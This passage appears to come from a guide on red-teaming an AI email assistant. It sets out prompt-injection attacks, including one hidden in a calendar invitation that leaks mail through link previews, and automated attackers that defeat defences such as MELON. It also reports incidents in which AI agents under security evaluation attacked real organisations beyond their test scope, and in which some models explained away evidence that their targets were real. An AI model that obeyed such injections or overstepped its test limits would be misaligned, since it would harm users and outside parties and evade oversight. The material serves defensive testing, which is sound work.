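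Wrong assumptions about the model are harder to spot because they often appear in the threat model as controls. For example, "the model ignores instructions in marked text" may be true in 95% of attempts with this year's model and 80% with the next. Microsoft points out that injections can also arrive in images, audio or video once a model accepts them. A reviewer who listed "text from email" as the untrusted input may not notice that the new model also reads the images.

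There is little research on how well threat modelling works, and most of it is about conventional software. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students analysed a system with STRIDE, a widely used checklist of threat types. Few of the threats they listed were wrong, but they overlooked many. Professionals probably do better, but the unfamiliar inputs of an AI product probably make the task harder.

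The mail assistant's maker can collect its own evidence with little extra work by having the triager note, for each valid outside report, whether the threat model already listed the attack route. If it did, and a control failed, the problem lies in the code or in an assumption about the model, and the team should have testers examine that control. If the route is missing, the reviewers overlooked an input or a way for data to leave, and they should check the other designs they have approved for the same gap.

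## Planning and running an offensive test

The mail assistant's threat model rests on claims that nobody has checked against the running product, for instance that summaries never load remote images. Testers check such claims by attacking the product. The maker's quarterly plan gives each engagement two testers and 300 hours, and only about a third of that time goes on looking for attacks:

| Stage | Hours |
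|---|---|
| Choosing the target, attacker and goal; writing the rules | 30 |
| Building the test copy, accounts, planted mail and logs | 45 |
| Learning the product | 35 |
| Looking for attacks | 100 |
| Measuring how often the successful ones work | 25 |
| Writing up findings and handing them over | 45 |
| Debriefing the designers | 20 |

A team that puts too little work into the other stages usually notices the problem afterwards, when an engineer can't reproduce a finding or someone asks which version the testers attacked.

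### Choosing the target, the attacker and the goal

The best target is one that both the threat model and the outside reports point to. Nine of last quarter's valid reports arose because text from outsiders can decide what leaves the mailbox. The next release adds a calendar reader, which brings another kind of outside text into the prompt. So the testers are testing every feature of that release that displays model output, sends something or contacts another server. They are not testing the memory for now, because the reviewers are about to change its design.

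The attacker is a stranger who knows the user's address, can send emails and invitations, and has an account with the assistant to practise on. The goal is to obtain one particular message, a fake password-reset email that the testers plant. It contains a random code that exists nowhere else, so if the code turns up on a server they control, the attack clearly worked. "Make the assistant misbehave" would be a poor goal, since even a rude summary would meet it.

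*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the standard scheme Microsoft's AI red team uses to describe its operations, taking an email assistant as the example. The table shows that example alongside this engagement.

| Part | Microsoft's example | This engagement |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's email | The release with the calendar reader, from incoming mail to the user's browser |
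| Actor | A scammer | A stranger with the user's address and a practice account |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Hidden text in an email makes the model output a malicious link | Hidden text in emails and invitations; exact steps to follow |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | Unknown until the testers find it |
| Impact | Stolen data or malware, if the user clicks | The planted message reaches the testers' server |

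A tactic is a stage of the attack, a technique is a method, and a procedure is the list of steps that lets someone else repeat it. Microsoft takes the names of tactics and techniques from two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, whenever it can. In some operations the actor isn't hostile, and the testers play an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact and working backwards to the attack paths that could cause it. For the mail assistant, that means first listing every way data could leave the mailbox. Testers who start from a technique are likely to waste time refining an injection on a screen that can't leak anything.

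### What Microsoft and Mandiant learned from their tests

The Microsoft paper is also the main published record of what a team learns from running many offensive tests. It covers more than 80 operations. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the targets were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, so about three-quarters were software built around a model.

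Much of the paper's advice concerns where testers should spend their time. Researchers often compute attacks from a model's internals, but most commercial products don't give the full access this requires. Microsoft's team found that handwritten prompts often worked as well or better. The team also got further by combining steps. In one operation, the testers used prompts in languages with little training data to learn which internal functions a product had, then planted instructions that made it write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to take users' private data. A team that examined each step separately might have rated them all as minor.

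Benchmarks and automated tools can't replace human testers. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, lets a company compare models on known harms, while testers can find harms that nobody has listed. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT widens coverage by generating attacks and scoring the results, but people still have to decide which risks matter and judge answers in fields such as medicine. Harmful content is harder to assess than a security flaw because harm is subjective. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect the work never to be finished, so they aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

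Their cases cover a wide range of weaknesses. In one, a model that accepts images as well as text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal acts but often complied when the testers wrote the request across a picture. This is a reason to test the mail assistant on attached images separately from the text of an email.

In the other case, a service that used generative AI to process video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video component. Without having to fool a model, an attacker could upload a crafted file that made the server request internal addresses, a flaw called server-side request forgery. The service's operators updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

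These lessons are hard for outsiders to check because Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many flaws they found, how often each technique worked or which operations found nothing. Their preference for simple attacks is probably right, but it may partly reflect which attacks the team tries first. Microsoft has since condensed the paper into a guide for business leaders, with the same eight lessons and no new cases.

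*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes how Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tested a client bank's chatbot before it went live. The testers found an exposed interface through which they took control of the database server. They also noticed that the user's browser sent the chat history back to the server in an easily edited form. The model accepted fake system messages that they added to this history, which let them make unauthorised changes to accounts.

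From such work, Daniels and Muneer advise companies to:

- secure the whole application as well as the prompts;
- verify conversation history before it reaches the model, for example with a cryptographic signature;
- discard any message from the user's side that claims system authority;
- scan and patch the ordinary components;
- send application and infrastructure logs to central monitoring, so that staff see attacks as they happen.

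Keeping the history on the server, where users can't edit it, would usually be simpler than signing it. A signature proves that the server once issued the text, but unless it also covers the user and the session, someone could submit an old history or another user's. The case comes from a firm that sells such tests, and Daniels and Muneer don't say how common the flaw is among its clients. But it does show that a stranger with an email address isn't the only attacker worth imitating, so the mail assistant's testers keep 15 of their 100 hours for imitating a dishonest customer who edits what the browser sends.

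### Decisions before the test starts

Testers can work with access to the code and system instructions, or with only what a customer sees. Aim Security spent about three months on Copilot before it reported EchoLeak, while the maker's two testers have 100 hours. Access to the code makes up for some of that difference in time. But people who have read the code tend to test what it does and overlook what it leaves out, so one tester might spend the first two days with only a customer's view while the other reads the code. Microsoft's experience suggests that neither tester needs access to the model's internals.

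Testers should do most of their work on a copy of the product, partly because sending 300 malicious emails in production would set off abuse controls. The copy needs the same model version, system instructions and list of permitted domains as the live service, and testers should compare the two configurations line by line. Some differences will remain. For example, if the live service has a spam filter that stops 40% of the malicious emails and the copy has none, an attack that works 18% of the time on the copy would work about 11% of the time on real users, until the attacker learns to get past the filter. After finding an attack on the copy, testers try it a few times in production, using only company-owned accounts.

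Testing the model alone takes little effort, and a script can make thousands of attempts. These tests can measure how often the model obeys hidden text, but not whether obeying it has any consequences in the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks that succeed on a bare model may not work on the product. In this engagement, the testers target the whole product and use the bare model only to pick out promising wordings.

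An offensive test can end when the testers reach their goal or when a fixed time runs out. Stopping at the goal saves money, but the company may learn of only one route and wrongly assume there are no others. A fixed time gives a longer list of routes and a known cost. The company can also set both a goal and a fixed time, so that each time the testers reach the goal, they record the route and look for another until the time runs out.

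When a test has a fixed length, the testers may spend all of it on the first obstacle. For example, they might try for four days without finding an email that makes the model misbehave. The threat model assumes that injection will sometimes succeed, so an engineer should then write the model's bad output by hand and let the testers see whether the later controls stop it.

Red teams normally don't tell the defenders about a test, but that isn't really possible in a company where the same eight people do both the testing and the defending. The testers can still learn whether the alarms work by counting how many successful attacks raised an alert. They should also give the person on duty a list of the accounts and server addresses they are using, because that person might otherwise dismiss a real attack as part of the test.

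### Keeping the test inside its scope

Since the mail assistant can write to anyone, a test of it can reach people who never agreed to take part. Several companies disclosed in 2026 that AI systems under security evaluation had gone beyond the test and entered other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that found three incidents across six runs. Most of these evaluations asked a model to break into an invented company. The testing firm Irregular had supplied the environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions told the model it had no connection. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found out in late July. Anthropic now counts four incidents, and a later, wider scan found no others as serious. OpenAI and Meta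 had similar incidents at Irregular, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its test to the internet so that the models could fetch tools as a real attacker would. AISI ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The agents had been told which systems to attack, but not how they could and couldn't use the open internet (OpenAI, 2026). In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI's models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about.

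These failures need different precautions. Checking the connection would have caught Irregular's mistake, but not AISI's, where the connection was intended. A clear instruction might have helped at AISI, but no one should rely on instructions to contain a model that can find new flaws in its surroundings.

People disagree about how much blame belongs to the testers and how much to the models. In Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, says many security people would see Anthropic's mistakes as "sloppy" and that a conventional security firm could be sued for similar ones. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the trouble to problems with internet controls that better use of existing safeguards could have fixed. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over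 ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints that the firm doesn't say how many incidents there were. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as both, because some models had explained away the evidence that their targets were real.

Irregular says this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run. A short trial beforehand will almost never reveal something so rare, and spot checks afterwards are also likely to miss it. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. A random 1% sample of its 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

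The companies and governments concerned have since published broadly similar checks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices from three US agencies, and Australia's government has published guidance under the title *Securing AI testing environments*. Before resuming most of its evaluations, the UK institute tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For the mail assistant, the checks come down to four:

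- Verified isolation. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its less-restricted models to allow no connection except to the model itself, and to verify this before every evaluation. The mail assistant's copy also needs a web server that the testers control and a mail server that delivers only to listed addresses. Before each batch of attempts, a script tries to open an outside website and to write to an unlisted address. The batch starts only if both fail.
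- Named targets. The rules list every account, address and domain that the test may touch, all of them owned by the maker. Irregular's invented company turned out to share its name with a real website, and the firm now wants to recheck names before each run, since somebody may register one at any time. The testers also write the mail in the test mailbox themselves. Real newsletters contain real links and reply addresses, which the assistant might use.
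- Live monitoring. Irregular found this hard because its logs are full of attacks by design, so ordinary alarms go off constantly. The mail assistant's testers have an easier job, because any contact with an unlisted address is wrong.
- A stop procedure. An unlisted contact ends the batch automatically and alerts a named person. Either tester can also stop the test without asking. The US agencies want operators to have a shutdown policy for monitor failures too, and to check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanism work before restarting, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.

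When the attacker is an AI agent, Anthropic also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the setup, which may turn out to be false. It also advises them to confirm that the task is possible, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look for another way.

The US agencies define these incidents as actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. They count anything a prompt injection causes as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition probably wouldn't cover a case where the testers' malicious email made the mail assistant write to a real stranger. The effect on the stranger would be the same, so the maker's rules should treat all contact outside the list alike, whatever caused it.

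The rest of the written rules are conventional. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists what a penetration test's scope normally contains: targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, what to do if testers encounter production data, and how long to keep the evidence. The maker should add the dates, the names of the people who approved the test, and confirmation that the model's supplier and the hosting company allow it. All this should fit on two pages, or the testers won't remember it when they need it.

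### Running the test and keeping the evidence

To prepare for repeated attacks, the testers give each attempt a fresh mailbox with its own random code, so that when a code reaches their server they know which attempt leaked it. A script also empties the assistant's memory between attempts. Otherwise a note the model wrote during attempt 12 might cause attempt 13 to succeed, and the testers would attribute the success to the wrong email.

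The logs should keep the full prompt, the model's output, every tool request and every outgoing connection. They should also record the configuration of each attempt: the model version, application build, system instructions and domain list. The SC Media commentary asks whether a testing firm that finds a mistake in its setup three months later could tell a client which runs it affected. In-house testers can face the same problem. If they discover that the copy ran an old domain list for two days, they can use the record to find and rerun the 120 attempts from those days. Without it, they would have to discard all their results.

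A few hundred attempts produce more text than two people can read closely. NIST suggests using a model to pick out the transcripts that people should read, and found that these models did best when given concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore. For the mail assistant, the model might be told to flag an answer that quotes an unrelated private message and to ignore one that only mentions the suspicious email. Somebody should also read a few of the transcripts the model passed over, chosen at random.

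Suppose that in the second week a tester notices that the app now shows a small preview beside every link in an answer. The company's server fetches each linked page to make the preview. She sends the test user a meeting invitation with hidden text that tells the model to add a link to the testers' machine, with the latest password-reset message in the link's address. When the test user asks about tomorrow's meetings, the answer includes the link. The server fetches it, which sends the planted reset code to the testers' machine without anyone clicking the link.

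She runs the attack 300 times. The model ignores the hidden text in 267 attempts. In 12 it writes a link too garbled to carry the code, and in 21 the code arrives. Those counts are more useful to an engineer than the 7% success rate alone, because they show that the model obeyed the hidden text in 11% of attempts and that nothing after the model stopped the leak once it had written a usable link.

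### Reporting an attack that works only sometimes

Several other attacks in the engagement never work, and the testers have to say what that means. If an attack truly succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The testers look for the highest $p$ at which such a run of failures would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

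If all 50 attempts at an attack fail, the testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 5.8%. To bring that limit down to 1%, they need 299 attempts without a success. For more than about 30 attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.

| Attempts, none successful | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Successes a day at that rate, with 1,000 exposures |
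|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

An exposure here means one malicious email or invitation that the assistant reads. The last column shows why 50 failed attempts are a weak result for a product with many users. At 20 seconds an attempt, a script needs under two hours for 299 attempts and nearly 17 hours for 2,995, so the testers have time to run the larger number only for the attacks that would do the most harm.

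How many times to repeat a prompt depends on the question. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures. Fifty attempts are enough to show a strong tendency, such as nearly every secretary being a woman, but far too few to rule out a theft that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

When an attack succeeds, the testers should report a range as well as a rate. The outside researcher's original four successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%, using a standard method, the Wilson interval. The company's own test, with 55 successes in 300 attempts, narrows that to between 14% and 23%. For the link previews, 21 successes in 300 attempts give a range of roughly 5% to 10%.

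These figures assume independent attempts and apply only to what the testers repeated. Sending one invitation 300 times shows how well that invitation works, but gives very little information about how a better-written one would do. Trying many wordings tells the testers more about the attacker's options, but the best wording can look more effective than it is by chance. Suppose they try 30 wordings ten times each, and every wording truly works 5% of the time. There is about a 93% chance that at least one wording will succeed twice or more, an apparent success rate of at least 20%. The testers should rerun the best wording from scratch and report only the second result.

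Repeating an attack matters much less when the control doesn't depend on the model. If the application's code refuses to send email to an unknown address without asking the user, testers learn almost nothing from the 300th identical attempt that they didn't learn from the first. Their time is better spent reading the code and trying odd cases, such as an address with unusual capital letters, a mailing list, or a known contact whose mail forwards elsewhere.

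A careful entry for a failed attack might read: "0 of 300 attempts, so probably below 1%, for this email, this model version and an empty memory." Engineers are apt to shorten that to "not vulnerable" when they copy it into a slide, and the testers should object. (Comparing rates between one test and the next raises further problems, which come up when measuring the whole programme.)

### Rating, handing over and debriefing

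The testers rate findings on the same scale that the triagers use for outside reports. They rate the preview leak Critical and record its 7% success rate in a separate field.

If the testers find a jailbreak, the scale for security flaws won't suit it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. It scores what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to deploy and discover, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. The mail assistant's testers can pass the jailbreak to whoever handles content.

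The preview leak shouldn't wait for a final report. The tester finds out who owns the preview code and shows that engineer the attack the same day, then files the finding with everything needed to repeat it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | Hidden text in an invitation makes the model write a link containing private mail; the server fetches the link to make a preview |
| What the user does | Asks about tomorrow's meetings |
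| Result | 21 of 300 attempts; true rate probably 5% to 10% |
| Where the other attempts stopped | Model ignored the text (267); unusable link (12) |
| Conditions | Model and application versions; fresh mailbox; empty memory; no spam filter |
| Severity | Critical |
| Evidence | Invitation file, replay script, logs of all 300 attempts |
| Suggested fix | No previews for links that the model wrote |

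The suggested fix is a deterministic control, since it works even when the model follows the instructions in the invitation. The field is labelled "suggested" because the engineer may know a better fix.

The final report can be short, since the engineers already have the findings. Its most valuable part is often the list of failed attacks, with the number of attempts at each and the control that stopped it. The list shows the designers which controls worked and saves the next testers from starting with the same ideas.

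The debrief brings together the testers, the people who reviewed the design and the engineers who own the affected features. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that work on AI has narrowed red teaming to technical probing, although the practice began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone approved it. A debrief can restore some of that challenge by having each designer write down, before the testers present anything, which attack they expect to have worked. If they all guessed a malicious email and the leak came through link previews, the group learns about its own assumptions as well as the product.

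The group then goes back to the threat model. The entry for image addresses is still correct, since summaries never load remote images. But somebody added the previews after the review, and nobody drew an arrow from the preview server to the internet. The designers add the arrow and look for other features that fetch an address the model has written. The person on duty checks the alert log against the testers' list of times and finds that none of the 21 leaks raised an alarm. The maker now has a second finding to hand over, to whoever runs the monitoring.

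## Testing continuously with automated attackers

The testers caught the link previews because an engagement happened to follow soon after an engineer added them. If the engineer had added them a week after the engagement ended, the leak could have stayed open for a quarter or longer. Nor will anybody book two testers for five weeks each time the model, the system instructions or a connected tool changes, so the checks between engagements have to run without them. The mail assistant's maker could arrange them like this:

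| When | What runs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every code change | A scan of the changed code; direct checks of each control | Coding mistakes; a control that somebody removed |
| Every night | 20 attempts with each known attack | An old attack that has become much easier |
| New model or system instructions | 300 attempts with each known attack | Smaller rises in success rate |
| Every week | An automated attacker with a fixed budget | Attacks that nobody has recorded |

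### Regression tests and code scans

A regression test checks that an old problem has not come back. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

Suppose the mail assistant's maker has recorded 24 attacks. Trying each one 300 times, at 20 seconds an attempt, takes 40 hours, or four hours across ten test mailboxes. The nightly run tries each attack only 20 times, which takes about a quarter of an hour across the same mailboxes. An alarm that goes off when any attack succeeds once would be useless, because if each attack works 1% of the time, four or five of the 24 will succeed at least once on an ordinary night. An alarm set to go off at two successes by the same attack goes off wrongly about one night in three. If one attack's success rate rises to 10%, that attack has a 61% chance of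 setting off the alarm on the first night.

The set should have two tests for the preview leak. One sends the malicious invitation and counts how often the code leaks. The other skips the model, gives the application a ready-made answer containing the dangerous link, and checks that the server requests nothing. This test takes a second and gives the same result every time, so the build system can block a release when it fails.

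Code scans look for mistakes before any attack exists. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) describes Aardvark, an agent that searches whole codebases for flaws and had already found new ones in open-source software. A scanner with the mail assistant's threat model could have checked whether the preview code fetches addresses that the model wrote. But it would have no code change to scan when a supplier changes the model.

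### How the loop works

An automated attacker is a program, usually built around a language model, that searches for new attacks. For the mail assistant, it would have the same task as the human testers, controlling the text of one invitation and trying to get the planted reset code to their server. OpenAI built one to attack the Atlas web browser's agent, which reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describes the one Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models.

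The attacker first proposes a text. OpenAI trained a language model to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts so that it makes similar ones more often. Shi and colleagues ran several search methods side by side. In the actor-critic method, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random fragments to a plain request and keeps those that make the target more likely to obey. TAP ("tree of attacks with pruning") follows several wordings at once and drops the least promising.

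Next, the attacker tries the text on a simulated product. OpenAI's simulator simulates how the browser agent would respond to the injection, then returns the agent's actions and private reasoning. The company's own attacker has an advantage because an outsider sees much less. Shi and colleagues tested the Gemini model on thousands of invented conversations, each containing a secret such as a passport number.

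Then the program scores the attempt. If the score is only pass or fail, 200 failures give almost no information about which came closest. Shi and colleagues first tried having a model grade the responses, but it had trouble ranking them. For TAP they instead counted how many characters separated the model's tool request from the one the attacker wanted. An email to the right address with the secret missing then scores better than no email at all. For the mail assistant, a link to the testers' server could earn part of the score even without the code.

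OpenAI's attacker can revise its text and try again several times before it chooses a final version. If the reasoning shows that the model ignored an invitation because the request had nothing to do with meetings, the next draft might present the link as a room booking.

Shi and colleagues' program kept a text only if it also worked on conversations the attacker had not seen, because a wording that succeeds on only one mailbox is little use to a criminal. They then gave the successful texts to another model, which wrote thousands of variations for use in training.

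Finally, the company changes the product and starts again. OpenAI retrains the agent on the attacks that beat it, and uses records of them to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the prompt. The mail assistant's maker can't retrain its model, which it rents, so it has to change the application or the system instructions. If engineers reword the instructions until all 24 known attacks fail, they fit the product to the test, much as they would by training on the attacks. They should set aside perhaps eight of the 24, without looking at them, to test the changes afterwards.

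### What the Atlas and Gemini programmes achieved

OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI says the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing campaign or in outside reports. The company retrained the agent and sent the new version to all Atlas users.

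OpenAI published no success rates. Business Ghana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. So there is good evidence that the automated attacker finds flaws, but no public evidence of how much safer it made the browser. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

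Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked on Gemini 2.0, then tested it both by replaying old attacks and by letting the attackers adapt to it. The training included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool, to see whether resistance learned on one would carry over to the other.

| Attack on the model alone | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
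| Adaptive beam search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Adaptive beam search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |
| Adaptive TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Adaptive TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |

Replaying the old attacks made the new model look about five times as safe. But TAP, which had to develop its attacks from scratch, still stole the passport number through the calendar nearly every time. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at the replay. Training almost eliminated successful attacks made of random text but did much less against persuasive prose, perhaps because the more capable model is also better at following instructions.

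Combining defences worked best. A warning near the end of the prompt, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success through the calendar to 6.2% on the retrained model. The warning would also hinder a user who wants the assistant to send her passport number to a travel agent. The figures exclude the other safeguards in Google's products, so they overstate the danger to a Gemini user. Shi and colleagues accept that training alone can't fully solve the problem. Cost is also little barrier to attackers, since a highly successful attack text against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost under $10 to develop.

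### Why fixed test sets mislead

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning or human ingenuity, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

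Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking outside text, let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard set, but an adaptive search beat it more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against a model trained to resist injection from 2% to 96%. The strongest of the four filters let through 71% of them.

MELON, a more sophisticated defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent requests the same action both times, the outside text must have caused it, so MELON flags an attack. An automated search for attacks got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it works. With that information, the rate rose to 95%, because the search produced injections that told the model to ignore them when summarising.

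Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A company should care about the effort too. Against GPT-5 Mini, the median successful search needed 58 queries with no defence and 110 with MELON, a small improvement. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fixes the plan before the model reads outside text, because their attacks would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore support putting design-level controls first.

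Large public competitions test models against people who adapt their attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 invented deployments such as a shopping assistant and a medical records system. More than 60,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed on every type of target behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The prizes came to $171,800, or under $3 per successful attack, although many of those attacks must have been close copies of one another.

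The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and replayed them. Most models, including models that had not taken part, broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within ten attempts. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on the others. The mail assistant's maker should keep its collection of old attacks when it changes its model supplier, because many will probably still work on the new model.

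The collection is also a fixed set, so it will go stale. Its organisers keep the scoring private and plan to refresh the collection with new competitions. A follow-up, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), requires the agent to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. One scenario is close to the mail assistant: a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at an almost constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, which a real stranger usually can't.

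### Figures from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a successor to the company's Atlas attacker. OpenAI trained the new attacker alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned one for resisting and still finishing the user's task. The defenders had to finish the task because an agent that refuses everything is safe but useless. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to help train GPT-5.6. One attack it had discovered earlier, inserting text that imitates the model's own reasoning, had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

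Developers also publish attack results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat summarises the February card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* quote the July card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Source |
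|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at the first attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
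| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | OpenAI |

The same model can be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another, so its attack success rate in coding is a poor guide to its safety as a mail assistant. Repeated attempts also aren't independent. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeds 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but it took 200 to reach that figure. Attacks must therefore succeed almost at once in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, and the average doesn't show which ones. The maker should look at the rate for each attack separately.

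The zero attack success rate for Opus 5's browser agent is impressive, but 129 failures by attackers are still compatible with a true rate of about 2% on similar scenarios. The result also depends on how good Anthropic's attackers were.

GPT-5.6 Sol has the most puzzling pair of figures. If the 15 attempts were independent, the 20.0% attack success rate on the outside benchmark would mean about 1.5% per attempt, some 30 times the rate at which GPT-Red's direct injections succeed. The tests cover different kinds of injection, and the higher figure comes from a competitor's system card. But GPT-5.5 scored 20.8% on the same outside benchmark, so the new model barely improved. A plausible explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned to resist the particular attacker that helped to train it.

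### What people find and programs miss

Evidence on whether people or programs are better attackers is mixed. Nasr and colleagues compared them on 29 scenarios. For every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search program, allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours people, because it counts hundreds of them as one attacker and gives the program a single run. Of the three individuals who tried all 29, one did better than the program, at 75%, and two did worse.

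By contrast, GPT-Red outperformed human testers in OpenAI's own measurement, successfully attacking GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from Dziemian and colleagues, against 13% for the humans. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts either side had. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of a vending machine agent in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order.

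In all these comparisons, somebody had already chosen the scenario, the goal and the place where the attacker could write. People still seem to be better at making those choices. Google DeepMind's staff found the first successful injections against Gemini by hand, and automated the work when they couldn't keep up with new versions. The mail assistant's tester noticed a preview on her screen and wondered which computer had fetched it. A program trying thousands of invitations against a simulator without previews would have missed this.

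*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) supports the same conclusion for conventional hacking. In the hardest and most realistic challenge it analysed, every autonomous agent worked out the system's overall design, but many failed to act on the details. The paper concludes that such agents are limited by their domain knowledge. Problems with the test environment also held them back, so the result is weaker evidence of that limit than it first appears. It makes sense for the maker to have the program test known attack routes every week and to spend the testers' 100 hours on finding new ones.

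### Agents that attack the company's own systems

The loop described so far attacks a model through the text it reads. Companies are also building agents that attack servers, cloud accounts and web applications, including the ordinary infrastructure that holds the mail assistant's credentials.

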